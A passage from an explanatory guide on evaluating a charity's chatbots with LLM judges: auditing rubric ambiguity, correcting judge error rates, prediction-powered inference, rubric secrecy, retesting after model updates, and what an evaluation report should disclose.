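| The rule clearly supports the judge, or people labelled similar texts differently | A faulty human label | Check the labels and leave the rule alone | 2 |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory | A defect in the guideline | Clarify the wording without changing the meaning | 4 |
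| Only a new rule would settle the case | A gap in the policy | Ask the people responsible for the policy | 1 |

The charity's four unclear items might all contain sentences like "You've worked so hard, and it shows". The staff agree that this is praise for weight loss, but that isn't written in the policy.

Tai and Li found similar gaps in published codebooks. They had Llama 3.3 70B label reports of political violence in Pakistan. The codebook defined an assassination as the deliberate targeting of a victim, but a note under the definition applied the label to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li corrected the note and clarified when to use the category "Other". On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The average over all twelve categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed the improvement.

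The model also missed more than half of the government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li left that rule as it was because the human labels were inconsistent. When security forces destroyed the houses of suspected militants, annotators labelled some reports as attacks on civilians and nearly identical ones as attacks on fighters. A stricter prompt can't fix inconsistent labels, and a judge that learned to reproduce them would only copy the inconsistency.

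Guidelines can be less complete than their authors realise. For the second codebook, on how governments claim credit for decisions at European summits, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Tai and Li cite a later study in which independent coders, working from the published text, reached about 0.43. The original team had probably agreed on conventions that it never wrote down. A model judge has only the written text and its prior, which it may use to fill the gaps.

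To investigate why a judge broke a clear rule, which the audit can't show, the charity can compare error rates. Judge Y is wrong on 8% of replies where the policies agree and 12% where they differ, so most of its errors on the special rules may be ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the results for Judge X, which is wrong on 2% of replies where the policies agree and 50% where they differ.

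Clearer wording may help one judge and hurt another. Tai and Li also tested the model Gemma 4 31B, and the changes to the Pakistan codebook helped it too. But when they revised the credit codebook to fix an error Gemma made, Gemma's F1 on the affected category rose by 0.044, while Llama's average F1 fell by 0.035. The charity therefore has to test any new wording on the judge it will use.

The final step may need more items than the charity has. According to a rule of thumb from Tai and Li, if a revision corrects errors in a share p of the items and causes no new errors, a test needs about 8/p items to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The unclear sentence affects 4 of the 100 items, so the charity would need about 200 new items, which would take about 20 hours to label. It could reasonably fix the sentence without proof that this helps, as long as it reports the fix as untested.

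He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, found a quicker way to locate unclear rules. Six models labelled 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early codebook. Experts then labelled some of the utterances on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons, and another model used these explanations to revise the codebook. Models that used the revised codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that experts had refined over six months. The extra work took the experts only a few hours. But if all the models learned that praising weight loss is kind, they will agree, and this method won't select the item. The method is therefore good for finding ambiguity but can't replace the adherence test.

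### From verdicts to a published result

The share of replies that the judge flags is not the share that breaks the policy, because the judge misses some violations and flags some acceptable replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction, which in this case is

true share ≈ (flagged share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of violations that the judge flags and q₀ is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Evaluators estimate both from human labels.

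The correction can make results less accurate if evaluators use the same q₀ and q₁ for every tested model. Suppose the charity had chosen judge X, which flags 95% of ordinary violations, 50% of violations of the special rules, and 2% of acceptable replies. Both chatbots break the policy in 20% of replies, but most of Birch's violations are of the special rules.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with ordinary violations | 15% | 5% |
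| Replies that break only a special rule | 5% | 15% |
| Replies that judge X flags | 18.4% | 13.9% |
| Corrected with the same q₀ and q₁ for both | 23.2% | 16.8% |
| Corrected with separate q₀ and q₁ | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Birch looks better because the judge overlooks the rules that Birch breaks, and the shared correction widens the gap from 4.5 to 6.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to report how much the judge's quality, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 (the denominator of the formula), differs between the tested models. J is 0.82 for Alder and 0.59 for Birch, which is a clear reason not to use one correction for both.

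The charity uses judge Y and labels 200 random replies from each chatbot. It combines these labels with the judge's verdicts through prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques that the International Network suggests. The estimate is the share that the judge flags in a large unlabelled sample, plus the average difference between human and judge on the labelled one. Suppose Y flags 24% of Alder's replies in both samples, and the staff find violations in 20% of the labelled ones:

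24% + (20% − 24%) = 20%

With 2,000 unlabelled replies, the margin is about 4.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would also give 20%, with a margin of 5.5 points. Adding the judge therefore reduces the margin about as much as 100 extra human labels, which would take five hours. Having the judge grade 20,000 replies would only reduce the margin to about 4.1 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample. A judge saves much more work when evaluators reuse one set of labels for many models, but sharing a correction across models then becomes risky.

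### Secrecy, scrutiny and bad policies

A private rubric is harder for tested models to learn, but outsiders can't check it. Anyone who read the rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues could have seen that they were lopsided. In July 2026, NIST chose to keep the test data secret in its new AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will start with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

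The charity can publish the policy, which its users have good reason to read, and keep the test items, labels and worked examples private. An independent clinician could inspect the private material. The charity could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full rubric before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the charity later releases the rubric, readers can use the hash to confirm that it's the version the judge used.

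If the policy is published, future judges may be trained on it and keep applying the old version after a revision. Evaluators should therefore date each version and, after each revision, test whether the judge follows the new version on items where the two differ.

A judge that adapts well to the charity's policy may also adapt to a bad one. Most judges followed the ball-sports policy even when that meant passing dangerous requests. This was correct in the experiment, but if someone at the charity accidentally deleted half of the policy, the same obedience would let dangerous replies through. The Claude judges' rigidity counted against them in the experiment but might prevent harm in this case.

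The charity can keep an adaptable judge and add a second judge with a fixed policy to check for the few things the charity would never allow. A person could review any reply that only the second judge flags. Every run could also include some replies that must fail under any version of the policy. If the main judge passes one, the charity stops the run and checks the prompt. These measures require a second set of verdicts and some staff time, and the second judge will wrongly flag some replies whose openness the charity wants to allow.

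### After an update

The adherence result applies to one version of the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that companies may change or withdraw commercial models without notice. Even without an announced update, a provider may run a model in a compressed form that behaves differently. The International Network also warns that outputs can vary even at temperature 0.

The charity should therefore rerun its 100 items after every update, and now and then in between. The human labels already exist, so this costs little. It should first run the unchanged judge twice to see how many verdicts vary by chance. By Tai and Li's rule of thumb, 100 items are enough to detect an update that makes about eight correct verdicts wrong and corrects none, but smaller changes will often go undetected. With an open model, the charity could keep its own copy and avoid unannounced updates, but it would have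 to run the model itself.

### What official bodies and researchers now ask for

Official guidance is voluntary and still developing. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. Comments closed in March, and as of December no final version appears to be out. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, published in August, with a four-stage method for organisations that, like the charity, are building their own evaluations.

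The International Network's July 2026 document goes into more detail on judges. It advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, consider using several judges or rubrics, and keep the judge's logs with the model version, provider and settings. On contamination, it warns that systems trained on a test's contents or format may score too high, and suggests keeping the questions or answers private. This advice is about the tested model and doesn't cover a judge that has learned a different guideline.

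An evaluator could follow all of this and still choose judge X. A representative sample of 100 replies would contain only about 15 that separate the two policies, so the margin of error on adherence would be 25 points. Few evaluators would look at those 15 separately when overall accuracy was 91%. LLJ Cards comes closer to addressing this problem, because its 45 questions include whether evaluators tested difficult cases and validated the criteria for the task. But none of the questions covers whether the judge may have trained on the items or the guideline.

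### What the report should disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists further details that evaluators should report, including how they built the rubric and how they counted refusals and unreadable outputs. The charity's report should draw on all of these recommendations and add the results of its adherence test:

- the judge's exact version, provider, settings, dates of use and training cutoff, and any relationship to the tested models
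- the full prompt and the edition of the policy, or, if part of it is private, who has inspected that part
- where the items and labels came from, whether they or the policy were public before the cutoff, and the result of any memorisation test
- which rules depart from the common standard, and how the evaluators found items that separate the two
- adherence on those items for each rule, with the number of items and the margin of error, alongside kappa on a random sample
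- how many people labelled each item, how well they agreed, and what a review of their disagreements with the judge found
- how the evaluators counted refusals and unreadable verdicts
- whether the scores are raw or corrected, the judge's error rates for each tested model, and which sources of uncertainty the margins include
- when the evaluators last repeated the adherence test, and how many verdicts changed
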